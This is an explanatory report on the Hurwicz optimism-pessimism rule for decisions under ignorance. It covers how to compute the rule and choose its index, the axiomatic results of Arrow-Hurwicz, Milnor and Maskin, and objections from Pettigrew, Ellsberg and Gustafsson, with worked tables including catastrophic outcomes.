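# The Hurwicz optimism-pessimism rule and how to choose its index when catastrophe is possible

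## What the Hurwicz rule says and how to compute with it

The Hurwicz rule is a method for choosing between options when nobody can say how probable their possible outcomes are. It scores each option by a weighted average of the values of its best and worst possible outcomes, and a person who follows the rule takes the option with the highest score. The weight on the best outcome, a number from 0 to 1, is the optimism index. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the rule in 1951, and it is also called the "optimism-pessimism rule" or the "criterion of realism". It is one of several competing rules in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose.

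The rule does not specify the index. Someone who sets it near 1 will accept large risks for large gains, while someone who sets it at 0 considers only the worst case. When one possible outcome is a catastrophe, as many people fear with advanced AI, the choice of index alone can determine the decision. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to justify choosing one index over another.

### The decision table and the scale of utility

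Decision theorists set out a choice as a table. Each row is an option, a course of action open to the person choosing. Each column is a state of the world: one way in which everything outside her control might turn out, including what other people do. Each cell holds the outcome of that option in that state. Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, uses the choice between taking an umbrella and leaving it at home. Leaving it at home when it rains means soaked clothes and a light suitcase; taking it means dry clothes and a heavy suitcase whatever the weather. Numbers then replace the descriptions:

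| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 15 | 15 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 18 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how good the chooser finds each outcome. Some decision rules use only the order of these numbers. A person who compares only worst outcomes, for example, has to know that soaked clothes are worse than a heavy suitcase, but not how much worse. The Hurwicz rule takes an average, which makes sense only if the sizes of the differences between utilities are meaningful. Here, the rule relies on the difference between 0 and 15 being five times the difference between 15 and 18.

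John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to obtain numbers of this sort. Their method assigns utility 100 to the best outcome under consideration and 0 to the worst. It then finds the probability p at which a person is indifferent between getting a third outcome for certain and entering a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If p is 0.6, the third outcome has utility 60. If her preferences among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, the method fixes her utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ. Ratios of differences between utilities are the same on every such scale.

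Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, notes that Hurwicz himself relied on this construction. Utilities measured with known probabilities can still be used where there are none, because the lotteries are only a measuring device. A person can use coins and dice to work out what the outcomes are worth to her, then use those values in a choice where nobody can tell her the odds.

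### Risk and ignorance

If the chooser knows the probability of each column, she is deciding under risk, and the standard advice is to maximise expected utility. To do this, she multiplies each utility in a row by the probability of its column, adds up the products, and takes the row with the largest sum. With a 10 per cent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 16.2 and taking it has 15, so she should leave it. With a 50 per cent chance, the expected utility of leaving it falls to 9 while that of taking it stays at 15, so she should take it.

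In a decision under ignorance, the decision maker can list the possible states but has no probabilities for them. Hansson gives the example of a contestant who wins a week's holiday at a secret destination. She must pack without knowing where the plane will land, so for all she knows, the chance of rain could be anything from 0 to 1.

The distinction goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated measurable from unmeasurable hazards and kept the word "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable ones. Many authors still write "decisions under uncertainty" where others write "decisions under ignorance". Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, thinks the first phrase is unfortunate because it seems to cover every choice whose outcome is not certain, including choices under risk. Hansson uses "uncertainty" for the cases between risk and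 ignorance, where a person knows something about the probabilities but not everything. For example, one morning he could say only that the chance of rain was more than 5 per cent and less than 99. He suggests that most real decisions may be of this kind. Hurwicz designed his rule for ignorance, where nothing is known about the probabilities.

In *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, Schwarz doubts that the extreme case ever occurs. He finds it puzzling that anyone should be unable to assign probabilities to the states, "even vague or indeterminate ones". He still thinks the imaginary case is worth studying, because the poor quality of the rules for it helps to explain why rational people always have probabilities. Pettigrew gives a possible real example, in which a person chooses her very first degrees of belief before she has any evidence, and so has no probabilities to consult.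 This example is unusual, and Schwarz's doubt is a serious one for ordinary life. But a person with vague probabilities, which Schwarz allows for, gets a range of expected utilities for each option instead of a single figure, so she still needs some rule for comparing ranges.

### The formula

For an option a, write max(a) for the highest utility in its row and min(a) for the lowest. With an optimism index α between 0 and 1, its Hurwicz score is

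H(a) = α · max(a) + (1 − α) · min(a).

At α = 0 the score depends only on the worst outcome, and the rule becomes maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. At α = 1 the score depends only on the best outcome, and the rule becomes maximax, which selects the option whose best outcome is highest. An option that yields utility 1 at best and 0 at worst has a score of α, so a person with an index of 0.3 is indifferent between that option and a guaranteed utility of 0.3. Hurwicz took the index to measure how optimistic or pessimistic someone is, while Pettigrew prefers to read it as an attitude to risk.

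Authors differ on whether α weights the best or the worst outcome, and confusing the two conventions reverses the meaning of the index. Hansson puts α on the worst outcome, and so reports that anyone with an index above 1/6 will take the umbrella. If α weighted the best outcome, the same people would have an index below 5/6. Pettigrew's 2021 essay puts α on the best outcome. The blog post *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) puts it on the worst outcome in its text but on the best in the formula that follows. If setting α = 1 in a formula gives maximin, α weights the worst outcome, and subtracting the published values from 1 converts them to the other convention. In this report, α always weights the best outcome.

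### Hurwicz's proposal and its rivals

Hurwicz proposed the rule in February 1951 in a three-page note, "A Class of Criteria for Decision-Making under Ignorance", number 356 in the Cowles Commission's statistics series. Pettigrew went through the surrounding notes for his blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* and concluded that Hurwicz cared less about this particular average than about the whole class of rules that depend only on the best and worst outcomes. The weights in such a rule could, for example, change with the distance between the two outcomes or with their ratio.

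At the end of 1951 Hurwicz gave axioms for that wider class in another Cowles paper, number 370. He and Kenneth Arrow published a tidier version, *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, in a 1972 volume honouring the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Hansson points out that Shackle had brought up the idea of an optimism-pessimism index in 1949. The mathematician John Milnor supplied the axioms for the version with constant weights in *Games Against Nature* (1951), his study of the competing criteria.

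Most of those competitors were recent. Von Neumann had proposed maximin as a strategy against an intelligent opponent, and the statistician Abraham Wald extended it to "games against nature", in which the opponent is the unknown state of the world. Minimax regret, which Sinn (1980) credits to Niehans in 1948 and Leonard Savage in 1951, computes a shortfall for each cell by subtracting the option's utility from the best utility in that column. It then picks the row whose largest shortfall is smallest. The Laplace rule treats all the listed states as equally probable and then maximises expected utility. It follows a much older principle, which Gustafsson traces to Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1774 and Hansson to Jacques Bernoulli, who died in 1705.

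### A worked table

Take two options, R and S, and three states. R could turn out very well or very badly, and S has a narrower spread.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Worst | Best | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 41.7 | 30 |
| S | 60 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 46.7 | 40 |

Maximin selects S, whose lowest utility is 30, compared with 0 for R. The Laplace rule also selects S, which has the higher average. Maximax selects R, whose highest utility is 100, compared with 60 for S. Minimax regret also selects R, which may be surprising because Hansson describes it, like maximin, as a rule for cautious people. The best utilities available in the three columns are 100, 50 and 30. R falls short of them by 0, 25 and 30, and S by 40, 0 and 0. R is selected because its largest shortfall is 30, while S falls short by 40 if state 1 occurs.

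The Hurwicz scores depend on the index:

H(R) = 100α + 0 · (1 − α) = 100α

H(S) = 60α + 30(1 − α) = 30 + 30α

With α = 0.2, the scores are 20 for R and 36 for S. With α = 0.5, they are 50 and 45. The two scores are equal when 100α = 30 + 30α, which gives α* = 3/7, or about 0.43. S scores higher below this threshold, and R scores higher above it.

Although both seem even-handed, an index of one half and the Laplace rule disagree here because of state 2, where S is ahead by 25 points. That lead has a weight of one third in the Laplace average and no weight in the Hurwicz score. The threshold would stay at 3/7 even if R yielded 1 or 99 in state 2 instead of 25.

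The same table shows why the rule needs more than an order of preference. If the utility of R in state 1 is lowered from 100 to 65, the six outcomes keep their order from best to worst, and maximin and maximax give the same results as before. But H(R) is now 65α, and the threshold rises from 3/7 to 6/7, so a person with an index of one half switches from R to S. By contrast, doubling every utility in the original table and adding 10 does not change the threshold. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, lists this independence from the choice of zero and unit among the axioms that all the standard criteria satisfy.

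### The threshold index in general

Suppose that option A has the better best outcome and option B the better worst outcome. Let b be the gap between the best outcomes, max(A) − max(B), and let w be the gap between the worst, min(B) − min(A). Both are positive. Subtracting one score from the other gives

H(A) − H(B) = αb − (1 − α)w.

A's advantage at the top counts with weight α and its disadvantage at the bottom with weight 1 − α. The two cancel when αb = (1 − α)w, and solving for α yields

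α* = w / (w + b).

The threshold is the gap between the worst outcomes divided by the sum of that gap and the gap between the best outcomes. Since H(A) − H(B) grows as α rises, A has the higher score above the threshold and B below it. For R and S, the threshold is 30 / (30 + 40) = 3/7. For the umbrella, it is 15 / (15 + 3) = 5/6. Going without the umbrella scores 3 points more in the best case and 15 points less in the worst, so only a strong optimist would leave it behind.

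The threshold depends only on the ratio of the gaps. If they are equal, the threshold is one half. If the gap at the bottom is nine times the gap at the top, the threshold is 0.9. Pettigrew gives an example at the other extreme, where one option yields 1 or slightly more than 1, and its rival yields either 1,000 or slightly less than 1. If "slightly" means one hundredth of a point, the threshold is about 0.00001, and practically everyone except a strict follower of maximin will choose the rival.

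A catastrophic outcome raises the threshold. Changing the 0 in R's row to −1,000, with the rest of the table unchanged, widens the gap between the worst outcomes from 30 to 1,030. The gap between the best outcomes stays at 40, so the threshold rises from 0.43 to 0.96. The threshold gets arbitrarily close to 1 as R's worst outcome gets worse, but it stays below 1 as long as that outcome has a finite utility and R still has the better best outcome. The choice therefore depends as much on the utility assigned to the catastrophe as on the index.

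Sometimes there is no threshold to find, because one option is ahead at both ends. Hansson's example of three ways to store nuclear waste contains such a pair:

| | Stable rock | Geological catastrophe | Human intrusion | Worst | Best | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | −1 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −1 | −67 | 50 |
| Method 2 | 0 | −700 | −900 | −900 | 0 | −533.3 | 800 |
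| Method 3 | −20 | −50 | −110 | −110 | −20 | −60 | 20 |

Method 1 beats method 3 on both the best outcome (−1 against −20) and the worst (−100 against −110), so its Hurwicz score is higher at every index. When one method leads on both outcomes, the threshold formula gives a value outside the range from 0 to 1 (here about −1.1), or a division by zero if the two leads are equal. Method 3 is still the choice under minimax regret, as Hansson shows, and under the Laplace rule, because it has the best average (−60, against −67 for method 1). Method 1 is not better in every state, since method 3 does much better in a geological catastrophe.

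That leaves methods 1 and 2. Method 2's best outcome is 1 point better than method 1's, but its worst is 800 points worse. A person would therefore choose method 2 only with an optimism index above 800/801, which is within about a thousandth of complete optimism. With more than two options, one discards any option whose best and worst outcomes are both worse than another's, compares the rest in pairs, and finds which has the highest score at a given index.

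If two options have the same worst outcome, w is 0 and so is the threshold. The option with the better best outcome then scores higher at every index above 0, and the two score the same only at 0, which is maximin. If they have the same best outcome, the threshold is 1, and the option with the better worst outcome scores higher at every index below 1. If they have the same worst and best outcomes, they score the same at every index, however much their intermediate outcomes differ.

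## The case that only the best and worst outcomes should count

Arrow and Hurwicz proved that a person in complete ignorance who accepts four modest-looking conditions must rank options by their best and worst outcomes alone, even though ignoring the outcomes in between seems to waste information.

Arrow and Hurwicz used "complete ignorance" to mean that the chooser has no prior information that sets any state apart from the others. Someone who insists on probabilities can express this only by giving every state the same probability, as the Laplace rule does. That probability depends on how many states are on the list, and Arrow and Hurwicz did not presuppose a fixed list. A person can list rain as one state, or list light rain and heavy rain as two. If she knows nothing about the weather, neither list is more correct.

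### The four properties

*Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) restates the properties compactly. Let P be a menu, a finite set of options that share a finite list of states. Let d(s) be the utility of option d in state s, and let f(P) be the set of options that a decision rule selects from P. The rule must select at least one option and selects several if they tie.

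Consistent choice concerns what happens when options drop off the menu. If the options selected from a long menu Q include some that are also on a shorter menu P, then the rule must select exactly those from P:

if P ⊆ Q and f(Q) ∩ P is not empty, then f(P) = f(Q) ∩ P.

A diner who picks fish from a menu of fish, beef and pasta must still pick fish when the kitchen runs out of pasta. A rule with this property always selects the top of some transitive ranking that compares every pair of options. Here a ≽ b means a ranks at least as high as b, and a ∼ b means they tie.

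Symmetry makes the names of the states irrelevant. Let h be a one-to-one relabelling of the states, let d∘h be option d with its utilities under the new labels, and let P∘h be the relabelled menu. Then

d ∈ f(P) if and only if d∘h ∈ f(P∘h).

The third property is the deletion of duplicate states, which Milnor called column duplication. If two columns of the table are identical, dropping one of them must not change the choice. In symbols, suppose that d(s) = d(t) for every option d in P. Let P′ be the menu without the column for t, and d′ the option d without its entry for t. Then

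d ∈ f(P) if and only if d′ ∈ f(P′).

Maskin thinks this property captures complete ignorance better than any other, because it means that dividing a state into substates doesn't affect the decision.

Finally, weak dominance requires that if the rule selects d, and another option e on the menu is at least as good in every state, the rule selects e as well:

if d ∈ f(P), e ∈ P and e(s) ≥ d(s) for every state s, then e ∈ f(P).

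This condition is mild. It allows d and e to tie even if e is better in some states and worse in none.

### What the theorem establishes

Write M for an option's highest utility and m for its lowest. A rule f has all four properties if and only if there is a ranking ≽ of pairs (M, m) such that

(a) if M₁ ≥ M₂ and m₁ ≥ m₂, then (M₁, m₁) ≽ (M₂, m₂); and

(b) f(P) consists of the options in P whose pair ranks at least as high as the pair of every other option in P.

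Two options with the same best and worst outcomes therefore tie, whatever their other outcomes are. If one option's best and worst outcomes are each at least as good as another's, it ranks at least as high. The theorem does not determine how to rank two options when one has the better best outcome and the other has the better worst outcome. An optimism index makes a difference only in that case.

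So the theorem yields neither a weighted average nor a value of α. Maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz rule at every index have all four properties. So does a rule that compares worst outcomes first and looks at best outcomes only to break ties, and so does the useless rule on which all options tie. A more interesting member of the family adds a limited bonus to an option's worst utility:

score = m + 10(M − m) / (10 + M − m).

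The bonus grows with the gap between the best outcome, M, and the worst, m, but never reaches 10 points. This is equivalent to a Hurwicz score with an index of 10 / (10 + M − m), which is 0.5 when the gap is 10 and 0.01 when the gap is 990. A person who becomes more cautious as the stakes rise could follow this rule without breaking any of the four conditions.

Maskin also points out that the theorem does not need von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. It holds even if the chooser can only rank outcomes, without saying how much better one is than another.

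### The proof for three states

In *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Pettigrew gives a simplified proof for three states that contains all the important steps. He merges duplicate states instead of deleting one, to the same effect. Here (x, y, z) gives an option's utilities in states 1, 2 and 3.

1. With only two states, (M, m) ∼ (m, M). Swapping the labels of the states turns each option into the other and leaves the menu as it was. If a rule selected only the first option, symmetry would require it to select only the second from the same menu, which is a contradiction.

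2. With three states, (M, m, m) ∼ (m, M, M). The columns for states 2 and 3 are identical, since both contain m for the first option and M for the second. Merging them leaves the two options from step 1, which tie.

3. Swapping the labels of states 1 and 3 shows that (m, m, M) ∼ (M, m, m). With step 2 and transitivity, this gives (m, m, M) ∼ (m, M, M).

4. Let x be any utility between m and M. By weak dominance, (m, M, M) ≽ (m, x, M) ≽ (m, m, M). The options at the two ends tie, so the one between them ties with both.

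Since x could be any intermediate value, it has no effect on the ranking. Condition (a) then follows from weak dominance. If M₁ ≥ M₂ and m₁ ≥ m₂, then (m₁, m₁, M₁) is at least as good as (m₂, m₂, M₂) in every state, and each of these options ranks equally with all others that have the same best and worst outcomes.

The third step surprisingly implies that, with m = 0 and M = 100, an option yielding 100 in one of three states is exactly as good as an option yielding 100 in two of them. The same argument applies to longer lists. With a thousand states, (100, 0, …, 0) and (0, 100, …, 100) have 999 identical columns. Merging those columns again leaves (100, 0) and (0, 100), so an option that yields 100 in only one state is exactly as good as one that yields 100 in 999 states.

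Pettigrew finds it remarkable that such weak and plausible axioms imply so strong a restriction. He also notes that the axioms are nearly inconsistent, since replacing weak dominance with strong dominance makes them contradict each other.

### The same result without states

The proof works by relabelling and merging states, but a similar theorem holds for choices without states. In *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010) consider a person who knows each action's possible consequences but not what would bring them about.

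Suppose four consequences, ranked from best to worst, are A, B, C and D. Action a leads to A in state 1 and C in state 2, while action b leads to B in state 1 and D in state 2. A table listing both states shows that a is better in each. Without the states, the chooser knows only that a could lead to A or C and b to B or D. For all she knows, b leads to B in the circumstances where a leads to C, so the argument from dominance no longer applies.

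Ben Larbi and colleagues replace symmetry, duplication and dominance with a single axiom, which they use alongside consistent choice. The axiom applies when every possible consequence of one action is at least as good as every possible consequence of another. If the same further consequence becomes possible for both, the first action must still be at least as good as the second.

Applying this axiom twice shows that intermediate outcomes don't affect how an action ranks. Suppose an action's possible utilities are 0, 25 and 100. The set {0, 25} is at least as good as {0}, so adding the outcome 100 to both sets makes {0, 25, 100} at least as good as {0, 100}. Likewise, {100} is at least as good as {25, 100}, so adding the outcome 0 to both makes {0, 100} at least as good as {0, 25, 100}. The two sets are therefore equally good.

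The axiom is a stronger assumption than it sounds. Someone who goes by the average of the possible utilities prefers {10} to {8, 9}. If 0 becomes possible in both cases, her preference reverses, because the averages are now 5 for {0, 10} and about 5.7 for {0, 8, 9}. She would say that the bad outcome is one of two possibilities in the first case and one of three in the second. A defender of the axiom would answer that the number of possibilities is irrelevant to someone who has no idea how likely they are. As Ben Larbi and colleagues acknowledge, other researchers have given axioms for rules based on the average and on the median, so the absence of states does not by itself require anyone to consider only the extremes.

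Their second theorem narrows the family by adding a strict version of the axiom. If every consequence of the first action is better than every consequence of the second, the first must still be strictly preferred after the addition. This excludes maximin, under which {0, 5} and {0, 3} tie, and maximax for a similar reason. The Hurwicz rule satisfies the strict axiom at every index strictly between 0 and 1. In practice the axiom rules out very little, because it still allows an index of 0.000001 and the rule that uses best outcomes only to break ties between worst ones.

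### From two extremes to a weighted average

In *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, his 1962 doctoral dissertation, Ellsberg (2001) suggests a way to picture what is missing. He compares the Hurwicz rule with the work of Shackle, who also thought that a decision between options with equally possible outcomes depends on one good and one bad outcome for each. If we plot each option as a point, with its worst utility on one axis and its best on the other, we can draw curves through the points that tie. In Shackle's theory the curves can take many shapes. The Hurwicz rule is the special case in which they are parallel straight lines whose slope depends on α.

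Milnor found axioms that force the lines to be straight and parallel. He kept the ranking of options, symmetry and column duplication, and added three conditions. Strict dominance requires that an option that is better in every state rank higher. (Milnor called this "strong domination", but it is weaker than strong dominance, which also applies when two options are equal in some states.) Continuity prevents a choice from flipping at the limit of a series of ever smaller changes in the utilities. Linearity requires that the ranking stay the same when one multiplies every utility in the table by the same positive number or adds the same number to each. Weak dominance no longer has to be assumed, because strict dominance and continuity imply it.

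Maskin reproduces the derivation. Since only the extremes matter, we can write any option as (M, m), where M is its best utility and m is its worst. Continuity ensures that some guaranteed utility, α, ties with the option (1, 0). By strict dominance, α lies between 0 and 1, because a guarantee above 1 is better than (1, 0) in every state and a guarantee below 0 is worse in every state.

Now take any option (M, m) with M greater than m. Multiplying all utilities by M − m and then adding m turns (1, 0) into (M, m). It turns the guarantee of α into a guarantee of

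α(M − m) + m = αM + (1 − α)m.

The two still tie, by linearity. Every option is therefore exactly as good as a guaranteed utility equal to its Hurwicz score, and a higher guarantee is better than a lower one by strict dominance. So the rule must be to maximise the Hurwicz score.

The axioms imply that the same α applies to every decision, but they allow α to be any number from 0 to 1. Maskin shows that one can drop continuity by assuming weak dominance directly. A rule that satisfies these revised axioms selects only options with the highest Hurwicz score for some α, though it may break ties in its own way.

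Linearity is the condition that makes the index constant. The limited-bonus rule satisfies all of Milnor's other conditions but violates linearity. Under that rule, an option that yields 10 or 0 scores 5 and is better than a guaranteed 4. If every utility is multiplied by ten, the option yields 100 or 0 and scores only about 9, far below the guaranteed 40, so the preference reverses.

The unit of utility is arbitrary, but that does not show that this is a mistake. A choice should not depend on the unit used to describe the same outcomes. Linearity, as Maskin formulates it, instead applies to decisions with different outcomes on a fixed scale, where more is at stake in one than in the other. A person could define her "10 points" as the difference in value between two particular outcomes, say a wasted afternoon and a pleasant one. Her choices would then be the same in any unit, yet she would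 still become more cautious as the stakes rose. Using one index for both umbrellas and catastrophes requires linearity in Maskin's sense, which is stronger than independence from the unit.

Maskin also considers what happens without numerical utilities. He finds it "perhaps a bit odd" for a theory that rejects probabilities to rely on utilities that come from preferences among lotteries. He replaces linearity and convexity with the assumption that only the order of the outcomes matters. He also adds a condition of weak pessimism, which requires that in at least one decision the rule selects an option whose best outcome is worse than that of some option it rejects. With the remaining axioms, these two conditions yield maximin.

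If the rule selects an option whose best outcome is lower, that option must have the better worst outcome. Since only the order of outcomes matters, the rule must make the same choice in every other case with this pattern, however large the loss in the best outcome and however small the gain in the worst.

### Milnor's comparison of four rules

Suppes (1955), in *Decision Processes*, his review of the volume in which Milnor's paper appeared in print, counted the paper among the book's definitive results. Milnor drew up a list of desirable properties and showed that none of the four best-known rules has them all. He then characterised each rule by a subset of the list. His comparison comes out as follows:

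| | Laplace | Maximin (Wald) | Hurwicz | Minimax regret (Savage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strict dominance | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Continuity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Linearity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Row adjunction | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Column linearity | yes | no | no | yes |
| Column duplication | no | yes | yes | yes |
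| Convexity | yes | yes | only at α = 0 | yes |

Ordering means that the rule ranks all the options on a menu. Row adjunction means that adding an option does not change the ranking of the others. Column linearity means that adding a constant to every utility in one column does not change the ranking. The Hurwicz rule also fails the convexity axiom at every index above 0, because an even mixture of two equally good options can have a lower best outcome than either.

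Apart from convexity, the rules differ on row adjunction, column linearity and column duplication. Each rule violates one of these and satisfies the other two.

The Laplace rule violates column duplication. Gustafsson illustrates this with an option that yields 8 in one state and 2 in another, and a rival that yields 1 and 7. The averages are 5 and 4, so the Laplace rule selects the first option. Splitting the second state in two changes the utilities to (8, 2, 2) and (1, 7, 7) and the averages to 4 and 5, so the rule now selects the rival, although only the description has changed. The Hurwicz rule selects the first option at every index α, both before and after the split, because the scores remain 2 + 6α for the first option and 1 + 6α for the rival.

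The TU Delft slides list column duplication among the axioms that all four rules obey, but the Laplace rule does not obey it.

Ellsberg considers repairing the rule by deleting all duplicate columns before taking averages. In Gustafsson's example, this restores the choice of the first option. But suppose a third option is added that yields 0 in one half of the split state and 1 in the other. The two columns are no longer duplicates, so neither is deleted, and the averages of the original options are again 4 and 5. The repaired rule satisfies column duplication but violates row adjunction, because adding a poor third option reverses the ranking of the first two.

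Minimax regret also violates row adjunction. In the earlier table, it selected R (100, 25, 0) over S (60, 50, 30). Adding a third option, T, with utilities (0, 0, 75) raises the best utility in state 3 from 30 to 75, which raises R's largest regret from 30 to 75 and S's from 40 to 45. The rule then selects S, even though T itself ranks last with a largest regret of 100. A Hurwicz score depends only on the option's own utilities, so adding T cannot change the ranking of R and S.

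The Hurwicz rule violates column linearity, the axiom that adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state should not change how the options rank. The options (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both have a score of α. Adding 1 to the first column changes them to (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), with scores of 2α and α, so the first option now ranks higher at every index above 0. The TU Delft slides call the axiom "bonus invariance", since the added amount is like a bonus that a person receives in state 1 whatever she chooses. It seems odd that such a bonus should affect her choice.

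Maximin fails too, but the example above doesn't show this because both scores are 0 at an index of 0. With two states, (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie under maximin. Adding 1 to the first column gives (2, 0) and (1, 1), whose worst outcomes are 0 and 1, so maximin now prefers the second.

This second example suggests a defence of the Hurwicz rule, though one that does not help with three states. The bonus turns the option (0, 1) into a guaranteed utility of 1, and a cautious person has good reason to value a guarantee. On this defence, if column linearity forbids her to take that into account, we should reject column linearity. With three states, however, the worst outcome is 0 on both options, so neither offers any protection. The option (1, 1, 0) yields something in two states instead of one, but that does not count under the Hurwicz rule, so even a deep pessimist with an index of 0.01 must prefer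 (2, 0, 0).

Anyone who insists on column linearity is close to accepting the Laplace rule, because Milnor proved that it is the only rule that satisfies column linearity along with ordering, row adjunction, symmetry and strict dominance. By symmetry, rearranging an option's utilities among the states does not change its rank, so the rows for R and S can be put in ascending order as (0, 25, 100) and (30, 50, 60). By column linearity, the smaller number in each column can be subtracted from both entries, which leaves (0, 0, 40) and (30, 25, 0). Reordering and subtracting again gives (0, 0, 10) and (0, 25, 0), and a third round gives (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 15).

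S must rank higher, because if (0, 0, 15) were no better than (0, 0, 0), repeating the argument for each state would make (15, 15, 15) no better than (0, 0, 0), which contradicts strict dominance. Each round lowers the two averages by the same amount, so the option with the higher average always ranks higher. The resulting rule treats the states as equally probable, although probability appears in none of the axioms.

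Given the conditions that all four rules share, anyone who wants to keep row adjunction must therefore choose between column linearity and column duplication. The TU Delft slides favour the Laplace rule because they treat row adjunction as very important, column linearity as less important and column duplication as unimportant. Someone who takes complete ignorance seriously would rank column duplication much higher, because she has no reason to prefer one way of dividing up the states to another.

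### When the axioms apply

Ellsberg has a reservation about two of these axioms, symmetry and column duplication. Most of Milnor's conditions could be requirements of rational choice in general, but these two describe the preferences of someone who is completely ignorant. A person who believes that one state is more likely than another has good reason to care which payoff goes with which state, and so to violate both axioms. Ellsberg complains that neither Milnor nor Luce and Raiffa, who discussed the same axioms in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*, drew attention to this difference.

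Ellsberg makes the point with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are yellow or black in unknown proportions. One bet pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red, and another pays $100 if it is yellow or black. With columns for red, yellow and black, the bets are (100, 0, 0) and (0, 100, 100). The last two columns are identical, so column duplication lets us merge them, leaving (100, 0) and (0, 100), which tie by symmetry. But the first bet wins with probability one third and the second with two thirds, and he thinks nobody would be indifferent between them.

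This is the second step of the proof, with m = 0 and M = 100. The tie that seems absurd for the urn lets Arrow and Hurwicz ignore intermediate outcomes. It is defensible only if the chooser has no more reason to expect one state than the other, which is not true of someone who knows how many balls are red.

Even a little information about probabilities can lead a person to violate the axioms. According to Ellsberg, she violates column duplication if she acts as though each of three or more states had some minimum probability, however vague she is about the rest. Accumulating evidence causes a similar difficulty. Suppes reports that Roy Radner and Jacob Marschak, writing in the same volume as Milnor, studied bets on a coin of unknown bias after it had been tossed several times, and found that the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret can both give counterintuitive answers.

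The theorem therefore supports the Hurwicz rule only when the chooser cannot say that one state is more likely than another. In Hansson's example of nuclear waste, symmetry does not apply if an engineer thinks the rock will probably stay stable, even if the engineer cannot estimate the probability.

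## The case that the outcomes in between must count

Even someone in complete ignorance may doubt that intermediate outcomes are irrelevant. Pettigrew gives two examples. In the first, called C and D here, the options differ only in the middle:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1.01 | 1,000 |
| D | 1 | 999.99 | 1,000 |

C and D have the same worst outcome and the same best outcome, so they tie at every optimism index. Yet D is as good as C in states 1 and 3 and almost 1,000 points better in state 2. The tie violates strong dominance, the principle that an option must rank above another if it is never worse and is better in at least one state. Every rule based only on the best and worst outcomes violates this principle.

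In Pettigrew's other example, one option has a tiny lead at both extremes:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 1.01 | 1,000.01 |
| F | 0.99 | 999.99 | 1,000 |

E's worst and best outcomes are each 0.01 better than F's, so E's Hurwicz score is 0.01 higher at every index. In state 2, however, F is better by 998.98. Pettigrew claims only that a rational person may choose F, but the Hurwicz rule forbids that choice whatever the person's index.

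### Banning dominated options

One could keep the Hurwicz score and add a ban on choosing any option that another available option dominates. Pettigrew notes that this rules out C when D is available. But it does not rule out E when F is available, because E is better than F in states 1 and 3 and so is not dominated by it. The rule therefore still requires choosing E over F.

The ban also has a cost. Take three options with the same best and worst outcomes:

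| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Z | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Y dominates X, so the repaired rule ranks Y above X. But Z neither dominates nor is dominated by X or Y, so it ties with both. A person who holds Y may therefore swap it for Z, and then Z for X, since the rule ranks the options in each swap as equally good. She ends up with an option that is worse than Y in state 2 and no better in any other state. The repaired rule thus violates the transitivity of ties, which Arrow and Hurwicz assumed.

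### Gustafsson's impossibility theorem

Gustafsson proved that no rule can satisfy all five of these conditions: a transitive ranking, symmetry, strong dominance, row adjunction (adding an option does not change how the others rank) and column duplication (splitting a state in two does not change the ranking).

The proof begins with two options and two states:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
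| J | 2 | 1 |
| K | 1 | 2 |

Swapping the states turns each option into the other, so J and K tie by symmetry. Now split state 2 into states 2a and 2b, and add a third option:

| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| K | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| L | 2 | 2 | 1 |

1. Without L, the options J and K still tie, by column duplication.
2. Adding L does not break that tie, by row adjunction.
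3. If K and L are the only options, they tie by symmetry, because they differ only by a swap of states 1 and 2b.
4. Adding J does not break that tie either, by row adjunction.
5. So J ties with L, by transitivity.

But L is better than J in state 2a and equal to it in the other two states, so strong dominance requires L to rank higher, which is a contradiction.

Gustafsson argues that the tie between (2, 1) and (1, 2) need not rest on a hidden assumption that the states are equally probable, because maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule all imply the same tie without treating states as equally probable in other decisions.

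He also identifies what the main rules give up:

| Rule | Conditions it violates |
|---|---|
| Maximin | Strong dominance |
| Hurwicz | Strong dominance |
| Minimax regret | Strong dominance and row adjunction |
| Laplace | Column duplication |
| Leximin | Column duplication |
| Protective criterion | Transitivity |

Leximin compares the worst outcomes first, then the second-worst if those are equal, and so on. It ranks J and K equally in the two-state table, but after the split it prefers K, whose second-worst outcome is 2, compared with 1 for J. The protective criterion, which Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied in 1988, is related to maximin.

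Gustafsson concludes that we should give up column duplication, because the other four conditions are all plausible. People have long objected to the Laplace rule because its advice depends on an arbitrary division of the states. If Gustafsson is right, this objection "proves too much", since every plausible rule depends on how we divide the states.

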